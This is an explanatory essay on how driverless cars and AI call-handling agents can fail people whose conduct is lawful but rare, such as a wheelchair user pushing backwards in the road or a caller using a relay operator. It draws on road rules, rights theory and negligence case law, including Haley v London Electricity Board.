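# Designing AI agents to respect permitted but rare behaviour by the people around them

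## What "permitted but rare" means

Behaviour is permitted but rare when the rules in force at a place allow it but few people there do it. Examples include cycling down the middle of a lane and telephoning through a relay operator, who reads a deaf caller's typed words aloud to the other person. Such behaviour raises a particular problem for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions among people, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and programs that make calls or payments. Developers build these systems largely from records of what people usually do. These records show how common a behaviour is, but not whether it is permitted.

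### A wheelchair user in the road

A woman is travelling along a street in a manual wheelchair. A delivery van has parked across the pavement, so she goes down a dropped kerb and carries on in the road. Her legs are stronger than her arms, and she moves by sitting with her back to where she is going and pushing off the ground with her feet. (The case is not fanciful: an accessibility researcher has reported trying driving software on a person who moves in just this way.)

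In Great Britain she may do this. Rule H2, in the Highway Code's *Introduction*, counts wheelchair users as pedestrians and allows pedestrians to use any part of the road unless signs prohibit them. However, Rule 1, in the Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, says people on foot should use a pavement if there is one, and Rule 38, in its *Rules for users of powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters (36 to 46)*, adds "when available". A pavement blocked by a van hardly counts as available. Both rules use "should", and the Code reserves "MUST" for legal requirements. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, though a court may consider it when deciding liability. Rule 36 classes a manual wheelchair as a "Class 1 invalid carriage", and nothing in that group of rules governs how the user propels it or which way she faces.

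Washington State has a narrower rule. The Revised Code of Washington's *Pedestrians on roadways* (2019) makes it unlawful for pedestrians to move along a roadway that has a sidewalk, but people with disabilities who need wheelchair access and cannot get it may use the roadway until they reach an access point in the sidewalk. The exception dates from 1990, according to The Northern Light's *Laws regarding using a wheelchair on the sidewalk*, and the legislature kept it in both amendments it passed in 2019. The state's definition of a pedestrian, reprinted in WSU Police's *Pedestrians and the Law*, includes any person using a wheelchair, however the wheelchair is propelled.

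The next curb cut can be a long way off. *Allowing the "Due Care" Standard to Apply to People Who Walk* (Chang, Comeau and colleagues, 2020), a paper for a state safety council, describes a stretch of Dexter Avenue in Seattle where the next one is more than a block away and is the entrance to a parking garage.

Under one of the 2019 amendments, a pedestrian whose sidewalk is inaccessible must keep to the shoulder or the edge of the roadway, "facing traffic" where possible. The drafters presumably pictured someone who faces the way she is going. A woman who travels backwards has her back to approaching cars if she moves against the traffic, and sees them only if she moves with it. The most natural reading is that the phrase specifies the side of the road, not which way she faces, but the section does not address her case.

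### Permission and frequency

Whether people may do something and how often they do it vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| Conduct | On the road | With a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and common | Walking along the pavement | Paying with a saved card |
| Permitted and rare | Pushing a wheelchair backwards in the road, past a blocked pavement | Phoning through a relay operator |
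| Forbidden and common | Driving at 34 mph under a 30 mph limit | Sharing a login that the service's terms restrict to one person |
| Forbidden and rare | Driving the wrong way along a motorway | Opening an account with a stolen identity |

Speeding is forbidden but common. According to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars broke the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. Much of the speeding seems to be slight. In a survey by the charity IAM RoadSmart, reported in Road Safety GB's *Number of drivers given points for speeding at its highest*, 61% of drivers admitted breaking a 30 mph limit in the past year. Almost half said they had driven at between 31 and 40 mph, and 1% at more than 70. *Speed. Check it or regret it* (2026), from the British government's road safety campaign THINK!, targets drivers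 who go a few miles per hour over the limit. Speeding is still unlawful, and 939,519 drivers received penalty points in 2025 for breaking a limit on roads other than motorways.

A cyclist riding in the middle of the lane is the reverse case. Under Rule 213, in the Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, drivers should expect cyclists to sometimes ride in the centre of the lane on narrow sections and quiet roads, at junctions and in slower traffic. The rule would still apply if only one cyclist in a town ever did this.

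An agent that judged what is permitted by how often it happens would therefore wrongly copy the 34 mph driver and treat the cyclist as an anomaly. The risk comes from the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the data a system learned from and how often each occurs. The data doesn't show which situations were lawful unless somebody adds that information.

### Liberty and claim

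Even if the agent has the information and the wheelchair user's presence in the road counts as permitted, it is still an open question what the agent has to do about her. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard account of why. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations, two of which matter here.

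A liberty is the absence of a duty to refrain. Hohfeld's own word was "privilege", with "liberty" as its closest synonym, and some later writers prefer "liberty", as the entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. A claim is a duty seen from the other end: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Write D(X, Y, φ) for "X has a duty to Y to do φ". Then:

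- X has a liberty against Y to do φ when D(X, Y, not-φ) is false.
- X has a claim against Y that Y do ψ when D(Y, X, ψ) is true.

A wheelchair user's liberty to travel in the road means only that she has no duty to stay out of it. She would have a claim against a driver only if the driver had a duty to slow down for her, and her liberty does not logically imply that duty.

Hohfeld gave the example of a shrimp salad whose owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he cannot eat it does not wrong him. Lord Lindley, a senior English judge, had moved from a man's "liberty" to deal with others, to a "right", to a general duty on everyone not to interfere. Hohfeld called that inference a non sequitur. He wrote that whether a liberty ought to come with protective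 claims was "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

If the wheelchair user had a liberty to be on the road but no claim, drivers could lawfully ignore her. Legislatures and courts have added duties to prevent this. The broadest is the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people one can foresee affecting. The Texas Transportation Code's *Pedestrians and Other Sidewalk Users* sets out the liberty and the claim in separate sections. Section 552.006 bans walking along a roadway only where the adjacent sidewalk is "accessible to the pedestrian", which leaves a person at liberty to use the roadway when it is not. Section 552.008 requires drivers to exercise due care to avoid colliding with a pedestrian on a roadway, whatever else the chapter provides. That duty covers even people who are not allowed in the road, so a claim can also exist without a liberty.

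Even if a rule-breaker is owed due care, permission still affects blame. In *Coombs v. Purrington* (1856), a woman in Maine was walking in the carriageway, beside a plank sidewalk, when a horse and sleigh came up from behind and injured her. Judge Appleton upheld the trial judge's instruction that she had a right to be in the street and that the jury could not infer negligence from that fact alone. The jury still had to decide whether she had been careful. Appleton relied on an 1832 English ruling that an infirm person may walk in the carriageway and that people driving there owe that person reasonable care. Commercial Motor's *When Pedestrians Must Pay* was still citing that ruling to hauliers in the 1950s. One judge, Cutting, dissented on the ground that nobody has a right to be in the street regardless of the laws of the road, and that isolating one fact from its circumstances would mislead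 a jury. He may have been right about juries, but his objection bears on the woman's share of the blame and does not change what the driver owed her.

Some of a driver's duties go beyond avoiding a collision. Under Rule 212 of the Highway Code, drivers should give people walking in the road at least as much room as they would give a car when overtaking. Rule H1 places the greatest responsibility on those whose vehicles can do the most harm, and says that a person's impaired sight, hearing or mobility "may not be obvious".

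### Three senses of "rare"

The word "rare" needs as much care as "right". Suppose one in every 1,000 people a driverless car encounters is moving in a permitted way that the car seldom meets.

Per encounter, that is a probability of 0.1%. An engineer looking at a single trip would reasonably expect not to see it.

Even at this rate, a fleet meets the behaviour often. If the operator's cars together meet 10 million people a week, 10,000 of those encounters are of the unusual kind, or roughly one a minute. If the cars mishandle 1% of these, they fail 100 times a week on this one kind of conduct. Fifty such kinds, each at one in 1,000 and none overlapping, would make up 5% of all encounters.

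The conduct is routine for the person who does it. The woman who pushes backwards does so on every journey, past every car. The 10,000 weekly encounters may also involve few people. If each person meets 20 of the fleet's cars in a week, there are only 500 of them. If the cars failed every time with these 500 and handled everyone else perfectly, their overall success rate would still be 99.9%. An average over encounters hides the fact that the failures all fall on the same people.

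Rates also depend on where and when they are measured. Chang and colleagues cite a 2017 assessment of Seattle's nearly 2,300 miles of sidewalk that recorded about 155,000 obstructions and other problems, or about 67 a mile. They add that ploughs often push snow from the street onto the sidewalk, and pedestrians then use the road. A car trained in a dry suburb with new sidewalks would have few pedestrians in the road in its data, but it would meet them often in a Seattle winter.

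### Neighbouring categories

Rule-breaking and emergencies are also unusual, but they call for different treatment. Rule-breaking is the easiest to separate, since a driver going the wrong way isn't allowed to be there, even if other drivers must still try not to hit him. An emergency, such as a driver collapsing at the wheel, is temporary and unusual for the person as well as the agent, whereas a wheelchair user's trip to the shops is routine for her.

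In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses a behaviour because the agent handles it badly, such as putting stickers on a road sign to confuse a camera or using a cloned voice on the telephone. Past frequency is a poor guide to how often an attack will happen, because others copy attacks that work. The relay caller isn't trying to exploit the agent, but a program that screens for anything unusual may mistake the long pauses and the third party on the line for fraud, and shut out a person who has done nothing wrong.

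Engineers call a situation an "edge case" when it is at or beyond the limits of what a system can handle. They call the many situations that each occur rarely the "long tail". Both terms describe a situation by its relation to the system and its data. A mattress on the motorway, a flooded underpass and a woman in a wheelchair may all be edge cases for the same car, but only the woman is permitted to be there and is owed care.

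Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road*, found that developers and the British law commissions tended to frame the problem in terms of edge cases and exceptions to the rules. Members of the public in focus groups and online discussions around Bristol wanted to know how the cars would follow the existing rules, for instance when overtaking a cyclist. These local discussions don't measure national opinion, but the participants had a point. Rule 213 of the Highway Code covers the cyclist in the centre of the lane, so she is not an exception to the rules.

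### How an agent perceives, predicts and plans

An agent can fail a person whose behaviour is permitted but rare at several points in the sequence of steps it follows. A driverless car repeats this sequence many times a second.

A self-driving car's software first takes readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It uses them to identify each object around the car as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or something else, and to estimate its position, speed and heading. Next it predicts where each object will be over the following few seconds, commonly as several possible paths with a probability for each. Then it plans a course and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted positions, and sends the plan to the steering and brakes.

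The perception software may miss the woman altogether as she pushes herself out around the parked van, or label her and her chair as street furniture. It may also detect her correctly but infer her heading from the way her body faces, which is opposite to the way she is moving. It then predicts that she will roll back towards the kerb when she is in fact coming out into the lane. At half a metre a second, she is 1.5 metres from her starting point after three seconds, while the predicted position is 1.5 metres the other way. That three-metre error is about the width of a lane. The planner then steers for a gap that she is about to fill, even though it may be working correctly.

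Not every car runs these stages as separate programs. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing from the British walking charity Living Streets, contrasts Waymo and Apollo Go, which combine several kinds of sensor with detailed maps, with Wayve, whose system learns from large volumes of driving data and doesn't use such maps. The more of the job a single learned system does, the harder it is for an engineer to tell whether a mistake began in perception or in prediction. Living Streets warns that anyone who "appears or moves in ways the vehicle's training doesn't expect" may be at greater risk. It gives no measurements for this, and notes that evidence on how the different approaches perform around pedestrians is still limited.

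A software agent goes through a similar sequence. When a program that answers a bank's telephone receives a relay call, it transcribes the speech, estimates what the caller wants and whether the caller is genuine, and then chooses a reply. It may transcribe every word correctly but still mistake the operator for an impostor and hang up.

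## How negligence law treats rare people and rare events

The duty of care covers only people whom a careful person would foresee affecting. It therefore protects a wheelchair user in the road, or a blind man on the pavement, only if courts count such people as foreseeable. English and American judges have argued about this for well over a century, mostly in cases about holes in pavements.

### The elements of negligence

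Negligence is a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim damages. In American law, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her harm (Caldwell, *A Disability-Inclusive Theory of “Ordinary” Care*, 2024). English law requires much the same.

Foreseeability bears on breach as well as duty, because the court then asks what a reasonable person would have done. The main considerations are how likely the harm looked beforehand, how severe it would be, and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Caldwell takes these from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a digest of American case law that many courts follow.

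### A blind man and a cricket ball

Early one morning in October 1956, John Haley, a blind telephonist, was walking along Charlton Church Lane in south-east London to catch his bus to work. Employees of the London Electricity Board were digging a trench further along the pavement. As a warning, they had laid a punner hammer across the pavement. This is a tool for beating down earth, with a shaft about five and a half feet long and an iron weight at one end. Haley's white stick passed over the shaft, and he tripped on the hammer before he reached the trench. According to *The Haley Judgment* (1964), from St. Dunstan's, a charity for people blinded in war service, he lost his hearing as a result of the fall and could no longer do his job.

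*Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964) concerned a hammer that the Board's workmen had put out to warn pedestrians of a trench. The hammer gave sighted people enough warning in daylight, but the courts had to decide whether the Board also had to consider blind people. Two lower courts found for the Board. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed them.

According to *The Right to Live in the World* (tenBroek, 1966), the Lords had figures showing 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and 107,000 in Great Britain, or about one person in every 500. They also relied on the common experience of Londoners, who were used to meeting blind people with white sticks on city pavements. Lord Reid accepted that one would be surprised to meet a blind person alone in some public places, but not on a city pavement. He saw no reason to treat a residential street differently,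 because "the blind people we meet must live somewhere" and most of them had probably left home unaccompanied. In response to the complaint that the Lords were making new law, Lord Evershed said that, whatever people could expect a hundred years earlier, appreciable numbers of trained blind people now used footpaths like this one, and their presence "cannot reasonably be disregarded".

The Post Office already put a light fence about two feet high around its own excavations, which a blind man would find with his stick. The Lords thought that such fences would cause no unreasonable trouble or expense.

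Thirteen years earlier, in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords had found a cricket club not liable. On 9 August 1947, Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill when a ball hit her. The batsman had hit it about 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood some 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter said it had been proved that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years. A neighbour whose house was closer to the ground remembered five or six balls in the last few years, but was vague about the number.

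Miss Stone argued that a single ball in the road was warning enough. Lord Porter replied that under so strict a rule nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car, because an accident is always possible. For negligence "there must be sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it", and the trial judge was entitled to find that the probability was too low.

The same test can require precautions for rare people but not for rare events. A ball could hurt someone in Miss Stone's road only if it cleared the fence, which happened about once in six years, and came down where somebody was standing. The hammer lay across Haley's path for as long as the men left it there, endangering any blind person who came along, so the only real uncertainty was whether one would come. Just one pedestrian in 500 is blind, but on a busy pavement that is enough to make a blind passer-by an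 ordinary occurrence.

### Cheap precautions and known weaknesses

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held in *The Wagon Mound No.2* (1966) that *Bolton* does not allow people to ignore every small risk. A ship had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because somebody failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding set fire to cotton debris in the oil, and the blaze destroyed boats and a wharf. The company that had chartered the ship was liable because a fire, though unlikely, would be serious and would have cost nothing to prevent.

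In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, Lord Reid reasoned that a reasonable man neglects a small but real risk only if he has "some valid reason for doing so", such as considerable expense, and that he weighs the risk against the difficulty of removing it. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid had said that a cricket club that could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. The two statements are consistent if expense can excuse neglecting a small risk but not a substantial one. A risk so fanciful that it would never influence a reasonable person calls for no precaution.

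The severity of the harm can also depend on who suffers it. Edward Paris, a garage hand for a London borough council, was almost blind in his left eye, and his employer knew. In 1947 he was hitting a bolt with a steel hammer when a chip of metal flew into his right eye and blinded it. Employers did not usually supply goggles for this work, and one witness had seen none in 37 years. The Court of Appeal held that a worker's disability was relevant only if it made an injury more likely, not if it made the injury more serious. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a majority of the House of Lords rejected that distinction and restored the trial judge's finding that the council had been negligent. Lord Simonds also rejected the distinction, but he dissented because he thought the risk too slight to require goggles.

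The council knew that Paris in particular had more to lose than his workmates if he was hit, although he was no more likely to be hit. The Electricity Board knew nothing about Haley as an individual, but it was enough that somebody like him would probably come past.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand put the balance between risk and precaution into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let P be the probability of an accident, L the loss if it happens, and B the burden of preventing it. A defendant who fails to take the precaution is negligent when

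B < P × L.

The formula can be tried on Haley's pavement with invented figures in the money of 1956. Suppose 500 people a day walk past and the trench is open for two days, which makes 1,000 passings. If blind people walked as much as everybody else, two of these would be theirs. Many did not go out alone, so take a tenth of that number, or 0.2. If one blind walker in ten trips over the hammer, P is about 0.02. If an average fall causes a loss of £500, then

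P × L = 0.02 × £500 = £10.

A fence that the crew carry from job to job might cost £1 for the two days. Leaving it out would be negligent unless fewer than one blind walker came along for every 50 trenches.

The formula therefore gives the same answer as the Lords, but it is less convincing as an explanation of their reasoning. Lord Reid asked whether this was the kind of place where one would be surprised to meet a blind person, not how many people used Charlton Church Lane or how often a stick would miss a hammer. Under the formula, the Board would not need a fence on a quiet enough street, but his remark about residential streets suggests that it still would.

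The formula also doesn't specify what to include in the calculation. Lord Denning had said in the Court of Appeal that barricades that could keep blind people out of trenches would be "too great a tax on the ordinary businesses of life". tenBroek replied that this ignored the cost of keeping blind people idle at home. He wrote that if all blind people who were able to work could get to work, the savings would pay for gold-plated barricades around every hole in the city. He gave no estimate, and the gold plating is obviously rhetoric. Still, a calculation that counts only injuries treats a blind man staying home as a saving, because it includes the reduced risk of a fall but leaves out any work he could have done.

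The economic school, as Caldwell describes it, takes reasonable care to mean precautions that are worth their cost, while theorists of corrective justice take it to mean the precautions needed for one person's freedom of action to coexist with everyone else's similar freedom. The corrective justice account seems closer to *Haley*. A two-foot fence would have let the Board dig and let Haley walk to his bus, even if he had been the only blind pedestrian on the street. But the Lords also considered cost, so neither theory accounts for the whole decision.

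### Testing the argument

Stated in general terms, the reasoning in *Haley* runs as follows:

1. People of a certain class are ordinarily present at the place.
2. Their presence there is common knowledge.
3. A modest precaution would protect them.
4. So a person who creates a danger there without taking that precaution is negligent.

The statistics only partly support the claim about presence, because a register shows how many blind people there are but gives little indication of how many go out alone. For that, the Lords relied on everyday experience, which was probably good enough for a London pavement.

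A more serious difficulty is that, under the requirement of presence, excluding people can reduce the care owed to them. If unguarded trenches keep blind people at home, few of them will be on the pavement, and the people who dig the trenches will owe them less care. Caldwell raises a related worry about an example in Dorfman's *Negligence and Accommodation* (2017), in which someone driving through a closed community of elderly people has to take extra care because many residents are likely to have disabilities. She objects that such a rule gives disabled people more protection in segregated places than in integrated ones. In a 1916 case about a blind man who fell into a seven-foot ditch, the Supreme Court of Iowa suggested a stricter standard that would avoid this difficulty. As tenBroek describes it, the city would be liable even if no blind man had ever used a walk in the town before.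 The court did not need to go that far, because this man had used the same streets for ten years.

What counts as common knowledge is also disputed. According to Casemine's summary of *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, the Board argued that it had no special obligation to blind people without specific notice of them. The Lords held that general knowledge was enough. Lord Evershed treated that knowledge as fairly new, but tenBroek disputed the history behind this sort of claim. He argued that blind people had been a familiar sight in the streets for centuries as beggars, and that only a blind man on his way to work had been rare. Some American courts had also accepted general knowledge much earlier. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Washington approved an instruction that a city is chargeable with knowledge that "the healthy and diseased and lame" constantly use its streets. A company whose vehicles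 record every encounter would find it harder to plead ignorance than a gang of workmen would.

The precaution in *Haley* was modest partly because the Lords expected a good deal of blind people. A light fence protects a blind person who uses a cane and stops when it touches something, but it does little for one without a cane. In an earlier case that the Lords declined to overrule, a blind woman, apparently without a cane, walked into a Post Office fence, pushed it ahead of her and fell into the hole, and the court blamed her. Lord Reid thought that only "the most foolhardy" would go out alone without a high degree of skill and care. tenBroek answered that many reasonable blind people did so, and that only a small percentage of blind people used canes. On his figures, the fence would leave most blind people unprotected, though presumably a smaller share of those who went out alone.

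Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the danger is real enough to pass the test in *Bolton* and the defendant has no good reason, of the kind described in *Wagon Mound*, for leaving it alone. The Board's reason was that if it had to guard against blindness, it would have to take precautions against every conceivable infirmity, and the burden would be unmanageable.

According to Casemine's summary, the Lords limited the duty in two ways. It covers only disabilities that a reasonable person would expect to encounter in that place, so it includes blindness on a city street but not rare individual susceptibilities. It also requires only what a reasonable operator would do, which in this case meant putting up an inexpensive fence of a type already in common use.

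This answers the objection on the facts of *Haley*, but not in general. Many disabilities might each be foreseeable and need only a cheap precaution, yet the precautions could be expensive in total. They can also conflict. tenBroek himself observed that level ground without kerbs is best for wheelchair users, whereas blind people use kerbs and well-defined walks to find their way. But one precaution often helps several groups, and a barrier around an open manhole protects everybody.

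A Scottish case of 1920, *M'Kibbin v Glasgow Corporation*, shows how a court can decide which precautions a city must take without calculating the cost of each one. One of the judges refused to accept that blind people may walk the streets only with an attendant. The court thought that guarding small holes in the street was no undue burden on the city but that padding its lampposts would be. tenBroek agreed about the lampposts and gave a better reason: they are not very dangerous. If courts first sort precautions by how badly people would be hurt without them, they have far fewer to consider than "every conceivable infirmity" suggests.

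### Whether the defendant needs notice

In American law the argument has centred on notice, meaning knowledge of another person's disability. Notice can be actual, as when a passenger tells the conductor that she is blind, or constructive, when the disability is apparent enough that a reasonable observer would have recognised it.

Some courts have made constructive notice very hard to establish. tenBroek describes a blind man who took a train alone, slept past his stop and got off in a switchyard in the small hours. He wandered for more than an hour looking for the station before an engine struck him. The court found that the railway was not negligent in leaving him to find his own way. "Sleepiness and blindness look the same," tenBroek remarked. Another court held that a woman's visible limp gave no notice that she needed help getting off a train, although an employee had helped her up its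 steps.

Courts still applied the rule in a 2015 case that Caldwell discusses, in which Judith Pucci drowned on a snorkelling excursion from a Carnival cruise. She had told the cruise line about her age and limited ability to swim, so Carnival may have owed her more care than it owed other passengers. She had not told the company that ran the excursion, and the court held that this company owed her no extra care. The same rule benefits drivers. Many states have "white cane laws", which generally make it an offence to fail to take care around a clearly blind person who is crossing the road. Washington's Supreme Court held in *Wright v. Engum* (1994) that the state's legislature had not meant to make motorists liable when they were reasonably unaware of the pedestrian's impairment.

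tenBroek, who was blind himself and had founded the National Federation of the Blind, wanted courts to start from a right. American legislatures had adopted what he called integrationism, a policy of "entitling the disabled to full participation in the life of the community". They had paid for rehabilitation and opened public schools to disabled children. In his view judges had to follow that policy whether or not they liked it, and its bare minimum was a right to use the streets on terms that made the right effective. He therefore thought *Haley* a grudging decision. The Lords had recognised that blind people were in the streets without committing themselves to the view that they should be.

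American cases gave his complaint some support. In 1942 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled against a blind salesman who had fallen into a trench. It said that a blind person was not negligent merely for walking alone, but did so "at great risk". In 1955 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled against a man whose guide dog had correctly stopped at the edge of a drop. The man already had one foot in the air and fell when he put it down. The court held that the city had no duty to guard a drop that was plainly visible by day, and that he had been careless of his own safety.

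Adam Milani, in *Living in the World* (1999), defended a notice requirement for drivers and others who meet a disabled pedestrian by chance. As Caldwell reports his view, they should owe a special standard of care only if they have reason to know of the disability, for example because they see a white cane. He was stricter with cities and landowners, arguing that after Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, they could not reasonably claim that they did not foresee disabled people using their facilities.

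Caldwell would abolish the requirement for everyone by making care for disabled people part of ordinary care, so that nobody has to announce a disability or look disabled to receive it. She points to the work the present rule imposes on disabled people. In an Italian study she cites, wheelchair users waited longer at crossings, and drivers disregarded their right of way more often than other people's. Deaf pedestrians waited no longer than others, but had to stay more alert and gesture to drivers, who would probably assume they could hear a horn. She also wants courts to count this work when they decide what was reasonable, and to stop reducing disabled claimants' damages for their own carelessness.

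Part of this disagreement comes from treating all precautions alike. The Electricity Board had to decide about its fence before anybody arrived, when it could not have had notice of a particular person, so the knowledge that mattered was statistical. In a passage that Caldwell quotes, Dorfman argues that the duty of care extends to victims whose presence is merely statistical as well as those whom the defendant has particular reason to expect. The railway, however, could have helped its sleeping passenger only if someone had realised that he was blind. Caldwell's argument is strongest for measures that a defendant must choose in advance, such as a developer's decisions about training data and sensors. It is harder to apply when a driver has to respond to one stranger. A driver can easily allow for the possibility that any pedestrian is deaf by relying on the brakes before the horn, but traffic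 would stop if drivers had to allow for pedestrians doing anything at all. How much a driver may assume about other people's conduct is a separate question.

### Different standards for the two sides

Courts also ask whether the injured person took reasonable care for her own safety. Her carelessness once defeated a claim, and in four states it still does. Elsewhere it usually reduces her damages, although most states bar recovery if her share of the fault is large enough, commonly half or more.

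Dorfman argues that in practice, contrary to what many lawyers assume, reasonable care does not mean the same for both sides. Courts hold defendants to a fixed standard, whatever their abilities, but make allowance for a claimant's physical disability when they judge how well she looked after herself. A review of his paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that he found no case in which a court had made such an allowance for the person who caused the injury. In a 1937 Maryland decision that he cites, the court instead required short drivers to be more watchful than drivers of normal height if their stature made it harder to see.

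Dorfman defends the difference on grounds of equality. The claimant risks life and limb, while the defendant risks only his freedom to act as he likes, so treating them as equals means letting her capacities set the terms of their interaction. The Jotwell reviewer accepted most of the legal analysis but thought the principle of respecting people "as they are" was too broad, since it would also seem to cover prejudice and laziness. He preferred the narrower principle that the law accommodates disabilities so that people can take part in ordinary life without impossible burdens. He also noted that courts increasingly compare the fault of both sides, which may lead them to consider defendants' personal shortcomings too.

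If courts applied the asymmetry to driverless cars, an operator could not excuse a collision by showing that its software was poor at recognising wheelchairs. The woman who pushes herself backwards would only have to take as much care as a reasonable person with her disability. But the *Restatement* calls for disabled people to take special precautions where their condition adds to the danger, and she might lose part of her damages if she came out from behind the parked van without looking over her shoulder.

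## What a driver, or a machine in the driver's place, may assume about others

A driver who slowed at every green light in case somebody ran the red would hold up traffic. Austrian and German law avoid this through the principle of trust, under which a careful road user may assume that others will obey the rules until there is reason to doubt it. English judges have set comparable limits case by case. Governments now have to decide how far a machine may make the same assumptions.

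### The principle of trust

Section 3 of Austria's road traffic code contains both the principle and a general duty of caution and consideration. The country's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof or OGH, has interpreted the principle to mean that a road user who has obeyed every rule that applies to him need not allow for the possibility that somebody else will break one, unless there is particular cause to do so (OGH, 1970). The court followed this ruling in 1972, 1980 and 1981.

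The Austrian law firm Harlander & Partner summarises the limits of the principle in *Principle of Trust*. Only drivers who behave correctly can rely on it, and they can no longer do so once they recognise, or should have recognised, that somebody is breaking the rules. The firm adds that unusual behaviour does not always justify immediate mistrust. A driver who sees a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards learns something about how she moves, but has no reason to think that she will ignore a red light.

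Under Austrian law, drivers also may not trust children, people with impaired sight, people with recognisable physical limitations, or anyone whose behaviour suggests that they do not grasp the danger. The OGH (1980) allowed an exception for children. A driver may trust a child only if the circumstances reliably show that the child is behaving correctly and, to that extent, guarantee that this will continue. A ten-year-old standing still at a red light with a parent might qualify, but one bouncing a ball on the kerb would not.

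In Germany the courts developed the principle, and legislation sets out the exception. Section 3(2a) of the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to rule out endangering children, older people and people in need of help, above all by slowing down and being ready to brake. As worded, this is stricter than reasonable care, but German courts have generally applied it where the driver saw such a person, should have seen one, or had a specific reason to expect one.

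In both Austria and Germany, the woman in the wheelchair belongs to a protected group, provided the driver can see the chair. The driver should therefore slow down for her even if she is breaking a rule.

### Lawful conduct that nobody expects

The OGH's ruling concerns only unlawful conduct by others. It excuses a driver who did not expect a car to run a red light, but not one who did not expect a cyclist in the middle of the lane, because the cyclist broke no rule. This is so even though drivers run red lights every day and, in some towns, hardly anyone cycles in the middle of the lane. The OGH was not ruling on rare lawful conduct, so the conclusion about the cyclist is an inference from the scope of its rule, but it is hard to see how a principle about trusting people to obey the law could justify ignoring somebody who does.

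A lawful act can still come too suddenly for any careful driver to respond. Suppose the wheelchair user pushes herself out from behind the parked van when a car is 8 metres away. A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes time t to react and then brakes at a deceleration a, needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ 2a

to stop. Take one second for the reaction and 7 m/s² for the braking. At 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s, the car needs 14.6 metres and reaches her before the driver has touched the brake. At 10 mph it needs 5.9 metres and stops short of her.

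The driver travelling at 20 mph cannot invoke the principle of trust if she was entitled to be there. He may still have been careful, because on an ordinary street with no sign of anybody behind the van, a reasonable driver probably would not have slowed to 10 mph to pass it. Without the principle of trust, the general test of negligence applies, and under that test the rarity of her conduct lowers the probability of harm and the delay from driving at 10 mph counts as a burden.

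Requiring drivers to cope with every lawful act, however sudden, would therefore be too strict, since they would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. A narrower rule passes the test: a driver who has time to respond to someone may not ignore them because their behaviour is rare. If the woman is already in the road 50 metres ahead, the driver has plenty of time, and it makes no difference that he has never seen anyone travel like that before.

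### How English courts draw the line

English law has no general presumption that others will obey the rules. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), where a bus hit a pedestrian on a crossing, Lord Uthwatt said that a driver need not anticipate "folly in all its forms" but may not disregard the forms that experience shows to be common. This standard is less generous to drivers than the OGH's wording.

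In *Eagle v Chambers* (2003), a car hit a distressed 17-year-old who was walking in the carriageway of a well-lit road late at night. Walking there was lawful but rare, and plainly unwise. The trial judge held her 60% to blame, but the Court of Appeal reduced her share to 40% because a driver who was paying attention would have seen her. Lady Justice Hale said that courts place a high burden on drivers because a car is potentially a dangerous weapon. She added that a court would rarely find a pedestrian more responsible than the driver unless the pedestrian had suddenly moved into the car's path.

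Drivers have to take precautions earlier when children are near. In *O'Connor v Stuttard* (2011) the Court of Appeal said that a driver who passes children playing beside the road has an "exacting burden", and the High Court took the same approach in *AB v Main* (2015), where a child ran out. The driver has to slow down or give the children more room while they are still on the pavement, rather than wait for a child to move and then brake hard.

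Other judges have worried about asking too much of drivers. In *Stewart v Glaze* (2009), a man stepped off the pavement by a bus stop straight into the path of a car, and the High Court dismissed his claim. The judge warned against using hindsight, or the standard of an ideal driver, to decide whether a driver took reasonable care. In *Ahanonu v South East London & Kent Bus Company* (2008), a bus had crushed a pedestrian against a bollard, and the Court of Appeal overturned a finding against the bus driver. Lord Justice Laws said that a court with time to consider fine details can end up imposing something closer to a guarantee of the claimant's safety than a duty of reasonable care.

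These results differ mainly because of what the driver could have seen in advance. Children with a ball are a warning, and so is a girl walking along a lit carriageway. A man waiting at a bus stop is not much of a warning, since nearly everyone there stays on the pavement until the bus arrives.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

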